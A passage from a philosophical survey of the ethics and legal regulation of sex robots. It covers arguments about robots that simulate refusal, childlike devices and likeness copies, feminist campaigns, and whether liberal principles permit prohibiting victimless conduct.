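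A manufacturer could instead program the robot to agree every time. Sparrow objects that such a robot would represent a woman who never refuses, and the belief that women are always available is one reason men disregard refusals. The robot represents such a woman for as long as it exists, whereas a pornographic film does so only while someone is watching. Designers of realistic female robots therefore face a dilemma. If the robot can refuse, some users will predictably ignore the refusal, and if it can't, its design insults women. Sparrow would weigh any benefits against these objections, but he suspects that there may be no ethical way to design a sex robot modelled on women. He suggests that designers could avoid the dilemma by making the robot look so much like a machine that sex with it represents only sex with a robot.

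The objection to the robot that always agrees is the weaker half of this dilemma. A man might play the same love song every evening and hear the singer declare her devotion each time, but nobody takes the recording to imply that women are always devoted to men. Similarly, a robot that always agrees might represent a willing partner each time without implying anything more general. Sparrow could answer that a robot, unlike a song, has a lasting body that stands for a person. People may see it that way, but his own account depends on what the community understands, and he offers no evidence about that. The objection also concerns a harmful belief about women, so it gives little reason to object to a robot modelled on a man.

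Sparrow accepts that representing rape is not the same as committing it, and that art would suffer if people treated every fantasy as a commitment. He turns to virtue ethics to explain why enjoying the representation reflects badly on someone even when it has no effects. Virtue ethics judges people by their settled dispositions, including their pleasures. On this view, a man who regularly enjoys simulated rape is cruel and sexist even if he never acts on it. Trying it once would tell us less about him.

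If enjoying simulated cruelty can make someone vicious, one might expect simulated kindness to make someone virtuous. Sparrow finds this awkward because he can't believe that patting a robot dog makes anyone kind. He suggests that virtue may be more closely tied to action than vice is, and leaves the question open.

### Equality in sex

Litska Strikwerda also appeals to virtue, but she begins with what makes sex good. According to Danaher, she follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who connected virtues with the goods internal to an activity. For example, a chess player who cheats may win the prize but misses what is worthwhile about playing chess well. Strikwerda holds that sex at its best is mutual, embodied and consensual, and that sex lacking any of these is incomplete.

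Incomplete sex can be tolerable. Masturbation, for example, isn't mutual, but it does not endorse sex that ignores another person's wishes. Strikwerda thinks that computer-generated child pornography is intolerable because it does endorse such sex, even if no child was involved in making it, and she says the same of childlike robots. Since sex between an adult and a child is always imposed on the child, an act that replicates it is "likely to erode respect for persons". She adds that people tend to treat robots as if they were alive, so the user's attitude to the robot is probably close to his attitude to real children.

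The claim about eroding respect is partly a prediction, and the assumption that the act affects no one else rules that part out. The remaining part is a judgement that endorsing imposed sex is bad even in private. This judgement covers childlike robots and, by the same reasoning, adult robots that simulate refusal. It doesn't clearly cover an ordinary adult robot. Using one is no less mutual than masturbation, which Strikwerda tolerates, so she could object only if the robot represented a woman on whom the user was imposing himself. Whether it does depends on Sparrow's question about how to interpret a robot that either says nothing or always agrees.

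### Kantian arguments on both sides

Gordon and Nyholm, in *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots*, ask whether Kant's ethics can settle the matter. Kant himself would have condemned childlike robots at once, but for reasons that few people now accept. He thought that sex was permissible only between a husband and wife, and that masturbation violated a duty to oneself. Gordon and Nyholm therefore consider what a modern Kantian could say. The permissive argument goes as follows:

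1. Only rational and autonomous beings, who have dignity, belong to the moral community.
2. Childlike robots are neither rational nor autonomous.
3. So childlike robots do not belong to the moral community.
4. So sex with a childlike robot violates no direct moral duty.

The fact that the robot is not harmed shows only that the user owes it nothing. He might still be violating a duty to himself or to real children. Kant's objection to cruelty to animals won't help here, because it relied on effects on other people.

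The argument against childlike robots uses Kant's rule that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means:

1. We must never treat humanity merely as a means, whether in our own person or in someone else's.
2. Using a childlike robot for sex shows great insensitivity to important moral issues.
3. Anyone who shows such insensitivity treats the humanity in himself as a mere means to questionable ends.
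4. So nobody should use a childlike robot for sex.

Gordon and Nyholm doubt that insensitivity amounts to using oneself as a mere means. Someone who tells a crude joke at a funeral is insensitive, but it would be strange to say he has used himself. They also note that most Kantians who write about sex today have given up the idea that a sexual act can violate the humanity in one's own person, because Kant used the same idea to condemn masturbation.

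A looser Kantian argument is that childlike robots degrade real children. Gordon and Nyholm see a difficulty with this, since young children don't know what a sex robot is and so can't feel degraded by one. But people can degrade someone who will never understand the insult. If care workers amuse themselves by mocking a patient with advanced dementia, they treat her with contempt whether or not she notices. The difficulty arises only if disrespect requires a target who could recognise it, and there seems to be little reason to think it does.

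The two philosophers conclude that Kantian ethics leads to no clear verdict on childlike robots, unless one accepts Kant's own views about sex or adds premises that are only loosely Kantian. One argument they discuss would apply to every sex robot. Some Kantians value sex as a form of mutual respect and openness between people, and a robot can't respect anyone, so sex with it can't be good in this way. That may be a reason to prefer a human partner, but it doesn't make using the robot wrong, just as the lack of companionship doesn't make eating alone wrong.

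### Robots modelled on a real person

Suppose a man asks a colleague whether he may have a sex robot made in her likeness. She says no, but he has it made anyway and uses it. She never finds out, and he treats her at work exactly as before. There is a good argument that he has still wronged her. Making and using a sexual copy of someone is a sexual act directed at that person, and such an act requires her consent. If she had freely agreed to the robot, he would not have wronged her.

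The argument relies on an account of objectification that Martha Nussbaum developed from Kant. Nussbaum listed several ways to treat a person as an object, such as treating her as a tool, as property, or as someone whose feelings don't count. Rae Langton added others, including reducing her to her appearance. Nussbaum thinks objectification can be harmless, or even welcome, between people who respect each other. It becomes wrong when someone uses another person merely as a means, as the man does when he overrides his colleague's refusal.

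It matters that the man intends to copy a particular woman. If a customer instead chooses a face and figure from a catalogue and the result happens to look like a woman he has never met, the robot does not represent her. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happened to look like Winston Churchill, and pointed out that the ant had not drawn a picture of Churchill. So the argument covers only deliberate copies made without consent. It applies to them whatever the robot says or does, and would also apply to a motionless doll.

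This is probably the strongest of the arguments, because it doesn't depend on a theory about the user's character or about how the public interprets robots. The hardest question is why a copy should be so much worse than a fantasy. If the man had only imagined his colleague without asking her, few people would say he had wronged her as seriously. One answer is that fantasies often come unbidden, whereas having a robot made takes planning, money and a decision to ignore what she said. The robot is also a physical likeness of her that somebody else owns. The same objection applies to sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people, yet many people see a wrong in them even if only the maker ever sees the images.

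### The comparison with video games

The philosopher Morgan Luck posed a puzzle known as the gamer's dilemma. Most people tolerate virtual murder in games but condemn virtual child abuse, although neither has a victim. Luck examined the usual explanations, including harmful effects and what the act shows about the player, and found that none justified treating the two acts differently. He concluded that we should permit both or condemn both.

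If robotic rape is wrong because it represents something that shows a defective character, then buying humanlike robots to "kill" them for fun may be wrong for the same reason. Danaher says he could condemn both but would rather not commit himself to that. He relies on Patridge's view that images of sexual violence have a special meaning because sexual assault has long helped to keep women in an inferior position. But virtual killing can have a similar meaning when it depicts a lynching or a genocide. This suggests that the objectionable images are those that make light of a real injustice, which would include some virtual killings.

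The source of the pleasure may explain the difference better, especially for childlike devices. Someone who enjoys a shooting game mostly enjoys aiming, competing and winning, and might enjoy it nearly as much if the targets were tin cans. The appeal of a childlike device, however, depends on its resemblance to a child, and the user's arousal is real even though he is only pretending that the robot is a child.

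Sebastian Ostritsch describes a more radical defence of games, on which much of what players do is neither moral nor immoral because they have temporarily stepped outside the ordinary rules, just as nobody blames an actor for the crimes of the villain he plays. Danaher replies that using a childlike robot is not a game, because the user's gratification is real. He adds that Ostritsch himself makes exceptions for games that affect real life and for games that endorse an immoral view of the world. The second exception would cover *RapeLay*, which rewards the player for rape, on the grounds that anyone who delights in it must share its outlook to some extent. The reply about gratification seems stronger, since people can enjoy a story told from a murderer's point of view without sharing his outlook.

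Gert Gooskens makes a similar defence using an idea from Edmund Husserl. When we look at a photograph of a friend, it is only "as if" we were looking at her, and when a player attacks someone in a game, it is only as if he intended to. Gooskens concludes that we can't call virtual acts right or wrong. Danaher answers that a person who cries at a painting of a starving child is really crying. He also argues that someone who uses a robot doesn't act through an image, because the user is in direct physical contact with the robot.

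Garry Young, whose view Mulert discusses, distinguishes between enjoying a simulation as a substitute for the real thing and enjoying it because it is a simulation. The second kind of user might fully understand what simulated rape means and enjoy breaking the taboo without wanting to rape anyone. Young thinks that what the simulation represents need not make this enjoyment immoral, even when the robot is childlike. He therefore challenges Danaher's claim that the user must either want the real thing or be insensitive. Danaher could reply that treating this particular taboo as entertainment is itself insensitive. That seems right about simulated child abuse, but less obviously right about simulated rape of adults, because some couples act out rape together and many people see nothing wrong with their doing so.

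### The comparison with role play

Adults who act out a rape by agreement simulate the same crime as the user of a robot designed to refuse sex. In both cases everyone able to consent does so, since the robot's user is the only person involved. Mulert cites a recent survey of 1,440 American college students in which 10 percent said they had taken part in some form of rape role play. The developers of *No Mercy*, a rape-themed video game that was banned in Australia, Canada and the UK in 2025, defended it by comparing it to what couples do at home.

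Mulert rejects the comparison. She starts from John Tillson's view that simulating a wrong is itself pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong unless something outweighs it, because it shows disrespect for the people who suffer the real thing. She argues that role play can cancel this disrespect when partners discuss the scene in advance, set limits and agree on a safe word that stops it. These arrangements protect the control over one's own body that rape violates, so the scene as a whole expresses respect. Similarly, pupils who act out bullying in an anti-bullying workshop do not disrespect its victims.

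The arrangements surrounding a scene have to oppose the particular wrong it represents. Mulert thinks it would be wrong for a woman to role-play a real rape victim whose case was in the news, because the woman's own consent does nothing to affirm the victim's control over her own body.

The user of a robot has nobody whose wishes he could respect. Mulert considers a robot that negotiates limits beforehand and responds to a safe word, but says this would only simulate respect. One could object that if simulated rape expresses real disrespect, simulated negotiation should express real respect. She replies that respect requires another being whom one acknowledges, whereas a person can show disrespect alone. Burning a rainbow flag alone in a bedroom shows contempt for gay people, but raising one there does not show them respect in the same way. This difference would also explain why patting a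 robot dog doesn't make anyone kind.

But people can also show respect when they are alone. A widow who silently tends her husband's grave shows respect for him, although he can't respond and nobody is watching. If solitary respect is possible, a robot's design might reduce the disrespect somewhat, even if it can't do what a partner's consent does. Mulert also concludes that using these robots is always impermissible, but she argues only that nothing cancels the wrong. On her own definition, other considerations could still outweigh it.

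The gamer's dilemma is also a problem for Mulert's argument. A person who plays a shooting game alone has no partner either, so by her reasoning he commits an uncancelled wrong against the victims of real shootings. She accepts that this is true of most simulations of wrongdoing with machines. Anyone who doubts that ordinary games are wrong in this way will want a further reason to condemn the robot's user, and the most likely one is the pleasure he takes in imitating rape.

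Mulert's argument covers robots that could simulate agreement but are designed not to. They might instead appear incapacitated, show reluctance or resist. She leaves out basic robots that can't simulate agreement at all, so a manufacturer could escape her definition by removing a robot's ability to do so. Sparrow warned about the same perverse incentive.

### Whether somebody is a victim after all

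The man who copied his colleague has wronged her, even if her ignorance means that he has not harmed her. Being wronged is enough to make her a victim. In her case, then, we can infer very little about whether the act has a victim from the fact that the robot is not one.

It is much harder to find a victim when the robot resembles nobody in particular. Even if simulated rape disrespects women, children and survivors of sexual violence, as Mulert says, it would be odd to conclude that the man on the desert island has millions of victims. Someone who mutters a racial slur in an empty house expresses contempt for many people, but none of them seems to have much of a complaint until his contempt affects how he treats them. It makes more sense to say that the man on the island acts badly but has no victim. Whether these robots make women worse off as a group is a different question, which the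 assumption of no effects sets aside.

The user may also harm himself. Sparrow argues that our dealings with robots can harm us by making us more vicious. If good character is part of a good life, the user could be harmed in this way even if he never regrets what he does. A person who freely chooses to harm himself isn't a victim in the usual sense, since there is nobody else to blame, though he might have a complaint against the manufacturer. The danger to the user's character is one of Sparrow's reasons for thinking it unethical to make robots for simulated rape.

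Some users of childlike devices are harder to criticise in this way. Moen and Sterri argue that people do not choose to be sexually attracted to children, and that someone with this attraction who uses a non-sentient substitute to leave children alone shows them respect. Danaher gives three replies. First, only a minority of the likely users are paedophiles, so the argument would not excuse the rest. Second, whether the choice shows good character depends largely on whether the device makes the user more or less likely to seek out a child. Third, a person who chooses the less bad option can still have a bad character, as does a man who beats someone up instead of killing him.

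The reply about consequences is a problem for Danaher, because his argument from character was meant to work without them. It would be better to judge this user by his motives and by what he has good reason to believe about the risk. The comparison with a beating doesn't quite fit either, because using the robot, unlike a beating, is assumed to have no victim. The argument from character is therefore weakest when applied to someone who sincerely wants to protect children. The claim that the device degrades children depends less on his motives, so it could still apply.

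### What remains for ordinary adult robots

| Argument | Robots it covers | Does it reach an ordinary adult robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the act shows a defective character | Those that signal refusal, and childlike ones | No |
| The robot represents contempt for women | Those that signal refusal, and perhaps all realistic female ones | Only if people see a robot that always agrees, or says nothing, as an insult to women |
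| The act endorses unequal sex | Childlike ones, and by extension those that signal refusal | Only if it represents imposed sex |
| The user degrades the humanity in himself | Childlike ones, and on Kant's own view all of them | Only for someone who would also condemn masturbation |
| The robot degrades real children | Childlike ones | No |
| The robot copies a person without consent | Those modelled on a real person | No |
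| Simulating rape disrespects its victims | Those that could simulate agreement but by design do not | No |

Sparrow's objection is the only one that applies to ordinary adult robots without implying that masturbation is also wrong, and it covers only realistic female robots. It is a better objection to making and marketing them than to using them. Sparrow says that designing a robot for rape expresses contempt much more strongly than using it, because the design takes a team of engineers, money and long, deliberate work. The same reasoning should apply to a line of robots designed never to refuse. None of these arguments gives a convincing reason to think that a man does something wrong if he keeps such a robot at home, treats it gently and thinks of it as a willing partner.

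## Whether sex robots harm women as a group

So far, the case against banning ordinary adult robots has assumed that using one affects nobody else. Many feminist critics reject this assumption, arguing that sex robots harm women, including those who never meet a user or see a robot. If they are right, sex robots have human victims.

The harm would be diffuse, meaning that it would fall lightly on many women and none of them could trace it to a particular robot. Diffuse harms can still be serious. Car exhaust makes people ill, even though the exhaust from any one car does not. But scientists can measure the particles in exhaust and explain how they damage the lungs, whereas people still disagree about whether sex robots cause this harm and how they would do so.

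### The comparison with prostitution

Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robotics at De Montfort University, made the best-known case against sex robots in 2015. Her paper *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'* responds to David Levy's book *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), which compares buying a sex robot with paying a prostitute. Levy welcomed the comparison and thought robots might reduce prostitution, but Richardson takes it as a warning. She argues that a man who buys sex sees only himself as someone whose point of view counts, and treats the seller as a thing. She cites a study of buyers in which one man likened buying sex to renting a girlfriend from a catalogue, and another said he felt sorry for the women, "but this is what I want".

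The second man knows that the women have feelings and disregards them. Richardson calls this a denial of subjectivity, which is one form of objectification. A robot would suit him because it has no feelings to disregard. Richardson fears that making machines for this kind of sex will reinforce relationships in which only one party counts as human.

In *Should we campaign against sex robots?*, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg reconstruct her argument. With the revision they make to its second step, it goes roughly as follows:

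1. Buying sex is wrong, mainly because the buyer treats the seller as a thing.
2. Sex robots copy this relationship and will encourage people to treat one another, especially women, in the same way.
3. So sex robots are ethically problematic.
4. So we should campaign against them.

The argument that sex robots harm women depends on the claim about encouragement. The wrong done to a woman can't simply transfer to a machine without feelings, so the robot would have to harm women by changing how its user treats people.

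In *Sex Robot Matters* (2017), Richardson answers people who ask why she cares about mere things. She says that if a practice is unethical for humans, it is unethical to extend it to machines. This can't be true in general. Forcing someone to wash dishes without pay is wrong, but nobody objects to using a dishwasher.

Richardson has a better point about where the idea of a sex robot comes from. Aristotle called the slave a living tool, but she replies that slaves were never tools, as their resistance showed. She thinks his mistake survives in arguments that treat people as property and machines as people. Someone who sees little difference between a prostitute and a machine may already have made this mistake about the prostitute. That is a serious criticism of that person, but it doesn't show that owning a robot would lead anyone else to think the same way.

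Richardson also argues that robots would not replace prostitution, because vibrators and realistic dolls are already on sale and prostitution has not declined. She cites figures in which the share of men who reported ever paying for sex rose from 5.6 percent in 1990 to 8.8 percent in 2000. But nobody was selling sex robots in the 1990s, and much else changed during the decade, including access to the internet. Expensive dolls that few men own could hardly have changed these figures noticeably in either direction.

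Danaher and colleagues think Richardson's picture of sex work is too bleak. They cite research by Teela Sanders and others, who found that only a minority of clients are violent and that regular clients and sex workers often respect each other. Unpaid sex can also be selfish, and people often ignore the feelings of those who serve them. If a customer gives no thought to how his massage therapist feels, the remedy is to treat massage therapists better, not to ban massage. Hancock (2020) also criticises the campaign's claims about similarities between sex workers and sex robots in *Should society accept sex robots?*

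Richardson could concede much of this. Even if only some buyers treat sellers as things, a machine that rewards their attitude might spread it. A common argument against banning prostitution is that a ban pushes sex workers into more dangerous conditions. This argument does not apply to robots because, as Danaher and colleagues acknowledge, a ban can't make the robots worse off.

### What the campaign has asked for

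Richardson launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015 with Erik Billing of the University of Skövde in Sweden. They modelled it on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Journalists, including Turco-Williams in *Campaign launched to ban sex robots* (2015), reported the new campaign as a call for a ban. Shortly afterwards, the Malaysian authorities stopped a conference on love and sex with robots. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), Danaher called this possibly the campaign's first significant "scalp", but cautioned that a direct link was difficult to claim.

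The campaign's aims were never quite clear. On its website, it opposed the development of sex robots but also asked computer scientists merely to examine their consciences. Danaher and colleagues found a single news report in which Richardson seemed both to call for a ban and to say that people should just "examine what it means" to create such robots. The difference matters because a ban requires much stronger evidence than a request that engineers think about what they are building.

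The campaign now calls itself the Campaign Against Porn Robots. In *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless* (Bongers, 2025), Carlotta Rigotti, a legal scholar at Leiden University, says the movement first called for a ban and now focuses more on opening the issue to discussion. *Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?*, FiLiA's interview with Richardson and her fellow campaigner Charlotta Odlind, gives the campaign's purpose as warning against normalising relationships with machines and dehumanising women. The new name also suits Richardson's wider research, which REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of university research, connects with revenge porn, online grooming and sex trafficking.

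The campaign still wants legislation. In *An Open Letter on the Dangers of Normalising Sex Dolls & Sex Robots*, the campaign and its allies urged the European Union and the UK Parliament to hold public consultations "ahead of developing legislation". The signatories included Collective Shout, an Australian group whose campaign manager, Caitlin Roper, argues for a ban in her book *Sex Dolls, Robots and Woman Hating* (2022).

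### The symbolic-consequences argument

In *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017), Danaher describes a scene from the television drama *Humans*. Some young men at a party switch off a female robot that has been serving drinks, and one of them plans to take it upstairs for sex. A young woman asks whether they would do the same to a woman they had knocked unconscious, and they give up the plan. The robot feels nothing, so her objection must concern what the act represents and what it might lead to.

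Danaher thinks that many objections to sex robots have the same structure:

1. Sex robots represent women in an ethically objectionable way.
2. If they do, making or using them will have bad consequences.
3. So sex robots will have bad consequences, and we should probably do something about them.

As Danaher points out, the last few words do not follow from the premises. "Something" could mean anything from a leaflet to a prison sentence.

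Sinziana Gutiu, a Canadian lawyer, gives the most detailed consent-based argument that sex robots harm women. She expects most robots to copy a stereotyped ideal woman who is always available. The user never has to ask, compromise or accept a refusal, so the robot reinforces the myth that women are always willing. Gutiu predicts that this will undermine efforts to improve how people understand consent, and that some users will withdraw from other people. Danaher notes some tension between these predictions, presumably because a man who avoids women has fewer chances to mistreat them.

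Much of the argument that sex robots harm women as a group comes from the feminist campaign against pornography, as Danaher explains in *Building better sex robots*. Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin drafted a law that would let women sue for the harm pornography did to them collectively. MacKinnon held that pornography is itself a way of subordinating women, as well as a cause of their subordination. Rae Langton and Mary Kate McGowan developed this claim using the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that speech can do things as well as describe them. For example, a judge changes a defendant's legal status by pronouncing the defendant guilty. Pornography might similarly set the rules for how men may treat women.

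If sex robots subordinated women in this way, there would be no need to study their effects. But a judge can change someone's status only because the legal system gives her that authority, and robot manufacturers do not seem to have anything comparable. They have too few customers to set sexual norms for a society. Pornography more plausibly has this kind of authority because its audience is far larger, yet Danaher describes even McGowan as cagey about whether the argument succeeds.

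Joan Mason-Grant suggests instead that pornography is a bodily practice that trains people to behave in a certain way. This fits robots better than films, because the user does something with his body instead of just watching. Roper makes a similar point about sex dolls, which she says let a man be both the actor and the pornographer. If watching teaches men to see women as objects, taking part could teach them more effectively. But these are causal claims, so they need evidence about what users learn.

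### Whether the symbolism can change

Danaher largely accepts the first premise. Makers deliberately make the robots resemble women, and buyers want a partner who is ready whenever they switch it on. These are good grounds for saying that many sex robots represent women as always available. But he thinks designers could remove this symbolism and society could come to interpret it differently.

A designer could give the robot a more ordinary body, make it signal agreement clearly and have it refuse at random. In their chapter, Danaher, Earp and Sandberg also consider a rule that every robot must give positive signals of consent. They say this rule would exclude, for example, "Frigid Farah", a reluctant personality that the makers of the Roxxxy robot advertised.

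These suggestions run into Sparrow's dilemma, since a robot that always agrees is the ever-willing woman Gutiu objects to, and a user can ignore one that sometimes refuses. As a partial solution, Bhardwaj (2026), in *Automating Sexual Injustice*, proposes giving robots refusal states that no command can override. The user would then never see the robot resist and then comply. But he could carry on with the unresponsive doll, as the young men at the party intended, because software can't give a robot a boundary that he must respect.

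Danaher also suggests that society could change what the robots mean. He borrows two examples from Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski. Among the Merina people of Madagascar, a husband who pays his wife after sex is showing her respect, whereas in many other places the payment would insult her. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea honoured their dead by eating them, but the practice spread a deadly disease, which gave them a strong reason to find another way to show respect. Danaher infers that if sex robots did enough good, people might have reason to change how they see the robots.

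These examples show that meanings can change, but that a change requires a lot of agreement. The Merina payment is respectful because wives as well as husbands understand it that way. A sex robot would stop representing contempt for women only if women saw it differently too, and its owner can't decide that for them. Danaher says the meaning could change, but he doesn't say it should. That possibility is a reason to doubt that the robots must always be objectionable, but it doesn't rebut the objection of a woman who finds them insulting now.

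### Whether anyone knows the effects

Danaher thinks the symbolism could change, so he puts more weight on the consequences, and he finds plausible stories on both sides. A man who regularly uses a robot may become impatient with women who expect him to ask for consent. Or the robot may give him an outlet for desires that would otherwise hurt someone, and a better-designed one might even teach him about consent. Women could also suffer without any change in users' behaviour if public acceptance of these products made them feel less welcome or respected.

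Thousands of studies have not settled whether pornography harms women. Some link it with sexual aggression, and others with more progressive attitudes toward women. A correlation with aggression may arise because hostile men seek out more pornography. Danaher suspects that sex robots have a stronger effect than films because they involve physical contact, but he does not know in which direction.

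Because we don't know what effects sex robots will have, Danaher suggests treating their introduction as a social experiment, an idea he takes from the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel. We expect years of trials before a company sells a new cancer drug, but Apple could release the iPhone without any comparable study of its social effects. A new technology is easiest to control early on, when we know least about its effects. By the time we know more, it may be too widespread to control. Under Danaher's proposal, manufacturers would first study a small group of users, then release the robots gradually, and stop if serious risks appeared. The users would have to give informed consent because the researchers would be collecting information about their sex lives.

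This approach could reveal a lot about individual users, especially if researchers also spoke to their partners. It is less suited to finding a diffuse harm. A trial with 200 owners could not show whether millions of women would feel slightly less respected in a society where sex robots were common. That effect might appear only after the robots had spread, when it would be much harder to address. Introducing them in some regions before others would help by letting researchers compare the regions, although news and advertising about the robots would still reach places that didn't have them.

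### The comparison with killer robots

In *Sex and death among the robots*, a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Anders Sandberg says he signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons but would not sign one against sex robots. Banning killer robots directly prevents harm to the people they would kill. The campaign against sex robots, he says, wants to make people nicer to each other by banning a technology that might make them worse. Books, computer games or dating apps could in theory also make people worse. Even a successful ban might therefore leave the problem in place, and other measures could do more for women and sex workers.

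Danaher and colleagues add that weapons are used on behalf of the state, which gives every citizen a stake in them, whereas a sex robot is for private use. A campaigner could claim a direct harm by arguing that sex with a robot is bad in itself, but Danaher and colleagues think this would require a very conservative view of sex, which would fit awkwardly with the campaign's concern for equality.

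A harm can be a reason for a ban even if it is indirect. Many countries ban cigarette advertisements because they predictably lead to more smoking, even though smokers still have to buy the cigarettes and light them. Sandberg accepts that the key issue is whether a ban would reduce the bad behaviour and whether other remedies would work better. For cigarettes, decades of research help answer these questions. A commenter on his post thought campaigns against pornography were a closer comparison, and the later change of name by the campaign against sex robots suggests the commenter was right.

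### Making better robots

The computer scientist Kate Devlin replied to the campaign in *In defence of sex machines*, published by Goldsmiths, University of London. She shares Richardson's concern about sexism and stereotypes but thinks it shortsighted to ban a technology that people could still shape. A machine doesn't have to be male or female, and she would like designers to explore other possibilities without carrying over old prejudices or prudishness.

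Her proposal fully answers the complaint if taken far enough, because a device that doesn't look like a woman can't represent women badly. But if it doesn't look human at all, it isn't a sex robot by Danaher's definition. Many buyers presumably want the resemblance, so they may not accept a device without it.

Danaher looks to feminist pornography for a way to keep sex robots humanlike. The director Candida Royalle showed women of different ages and paid more attention to tenderness in her films, and Tristan Taormino let performers help decide what to film and with whom. Other feminists care more about where and how people watch. Danaher would like similar changes for robots: more varied bodies and behaviour, more women involved in the design, and more thoughtful public discussion.

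Unlike sex robots, pornographic films have performers who can suffer during production, so treating them better matters even if the finished film looks the same. Involving women in the design of robots would benefit women in general mainly by changing the product. Danaher also admits that feminist pornography has remained a niche alongside the mainstream industry. He hoped that robots might do better because the market was still young, but in 2025 Rigotti told Bongers that sex robots still looked like the women in the average porn film.

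Bhardwaj objects to the designs on different grounds, using Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. One form is to give someone's word too little weight because of prejudice, as when a jury disbelieves a black witness because he is black. Bhardwaj argues that designers do something similar when they follow pornographic scripts and ignore what women report about their own sexuality. For example, they program robots to simulate orgasm on command or in response to penetration alone, although most women respond differently, according to the research she cites. Another form occurs when people lack the ideas they need to understand an experience. Bhardwaj thinks a robot on which consent is a setting could leave its user less able to understand consent between people.

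Bhardwaj's account makes part of the alleged harm easier to test. Researchers could ask users about female anatomy and sexual response before and after they used a robot, and compare them with people who hadn't used one. They could also check whether commands can override a robot's refusal. Her paper is conceptual and reports no such results, so it doesn't show that users are misled. Accuracy would solve only part of the problem, because a robot could simulate female sexual response perfectly and still give the impression that a woman is something to own.

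### Ban, design rules or limits on marketing

A diffuse harm can justify a ban if it is large enough and the ban would reduce it. Nobody has shown either for sex robots. The case for milder measures is stronger, because they need less evidence and can target a particular way the robots might harm women.

Rigotti takes a middle position. She told Bongers that a general ban would be symbolic, that nobody would enforce it, and that it would not end the oppression of women. She also objects to authorities who hide their reasons. Police closed a sex-doll brothel in Turin within two weeks of its opening in 2018, citing public health, but she believes the real objection was moral. She would make simulated rape impossible, encourage companies to design for women and LGBTQ+ people, and extend the European Union's rules on AI to cover effects on gender equality.

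A rule against simulated rape is the easiest design rule to defend because it targets the feature that most directly teaches users to disregard refusal, and it would not affect most robots. But it would be hard to apply to the robot's body alone, since owners may be able to load their own choice of chatbot. The rule would also have to cover companies that sell the software, and some owners would still write their own.

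Rules about the robot's figure would be much worse. An official who called a large-breasted robot degrading to women would come close to insulting women with large breasts. Danaher and colleagues also warn that restrictions on pornography have often affected sexual minorities most. After the Canadian Supreme Court's decision in *R v Butler*, the authorities suppressed gay and lesbian material while mainstream pornography flourished. Funding more varied designs would avoid both problems, though it might not change what most customers buy.

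Limits on marketing make most sense if the harm lies in the public message. Other women learn very little from a robot in someone's bedroom, but an advertisement that presents a robot as a woman who can never say no reaches people who would never buy one. Regulators could restrict such advertisements without entering anyone's home or proving that owners become violent. The restrictions would not change what a user learns in private, and in some countries they would have to satisfy constitutional protections for speech.

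Gutiu would rather let people sue. She suggests, for example, that someone whose marriage ends after their partner starts using a sex robot might claim damages from the manufacturer. The spouse could describe a particular loss but would struggle to prove that the robot caused it. A woman who objects to the effect of sex robots on women in general would have an even harder time proving her case, because she could not show which robot had harmed her or how much. MacKinnon and Dworkin tried to avoid this problem by treating the harm as collective, but the courts never upheld their law.

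## When the law may prohibit conduct that has no victim

Even if it is wrong to use a childlike device or a robot that simulates refusal, it does not follow that the state may forbid it. A man who skips his brother's funeral to watch a football match behaves badly, but few people think the law should punish him. Most people take the same view of breaking a promise to a friend, even though that wrong has a victim. The case for a ban therefore needs a further premise about what the law is for.

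Danaher's moralistic premise is that the criminal law may properly deal with some immoral conduct even if it has no harmful effects on other people. He claims only that anyone who accepts either of two theories of criminal law, one from Steven Wall and one from Antony Duff, should accept the premise. He does not defend the premise itself, and he has a lot of sympathy for the liberals who reject it. In the comments under *Should we criminalise robotic rape and robotic child sexual abuse?*, an online summary of the paper, he wrote that his argument might work as a *reductio* of moralism. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd would then have a reason to give up the theories that lead to it. He said this would not bother him greatly.

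Legal moralism is the view that the immorality of conduct is itself a reason to restrict it by law. Duff (2012), in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*, distinguishes this positive view from a negative one, which holds that the state must not punish conduct unless it is wrong. The negative view is easy to accept, because a conviction condemns someone, and it is unjust to condemn people who have done nothing wrong. But it gives no reason to ban anything. In 2014 Danaher explicitly assumed only the negative view, but his argument needs the positive one, which he openly adopted in 2019.

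### Harm and offence

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. As Duff points out, Mill meant this harm principle to limit "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as statutes, while leaving people free to reason or plead with someone. On Mill's view, a neighbour may tell the owner of a sex robot that he is disgracing himself, but neither she nor Parliament may force him to stop unless he is harming somebody else.

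Joel Feinberg held a slightly different version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he thought that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided that the law would work and no equally effective measure would have fewer drawbacks. He added an offence principle, which also allows the state to act to prevent serious offence to others. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg uses "liberalism" for the view that these are the only two legitimate reasons for a criminal prohibition.

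To explain offence, Feinberg imagined riding a bus on which the other passengers do one revolting thing after another. The experience does no lasting harm, but the rider can escape it only by getting off. He thought the law should weigh the intensity of the offence, and how easily people can avoid it, against the value of the conduct to those who engage in it.

If using a sex robot has no effect on anyone else, as Danaher supposes, the harm principle does not permit a ban on any of them, including childlike devices. Many people will find this hard to accept. Some will reply that a childlike device might make its user more dangerous to children, and the harm principle does allow the state to prevent serious risks. But that reply is inconsistent with the assumption, and it needs evidence.

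The offence principle permits a little more. The state could stop someone from using a sex robot on a bus, or a shop from displaying one in its window. Many people are also disgusted just knowing that someone is using a childlike device in private, but Feinberg did not think that this kind of disgust could justify a criminal law. These people are upset by conduct that they think is wrong, not by anything that the user has done to them. If their disgust were enough, the state could prosecute a couple for anything they did in private that their neighbours disliked imagining.

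By contrast, the harm principle may well cover the man who has a robot made in his colleague's likeness. If she has an interest in controlling the sexual use of her likeness, he sets that interest back, and on Feinberg's account this harms her even if she never finds out. A liberal can therefore support a ban on such copies without accepting legal moralism.

### Protecting the user's character

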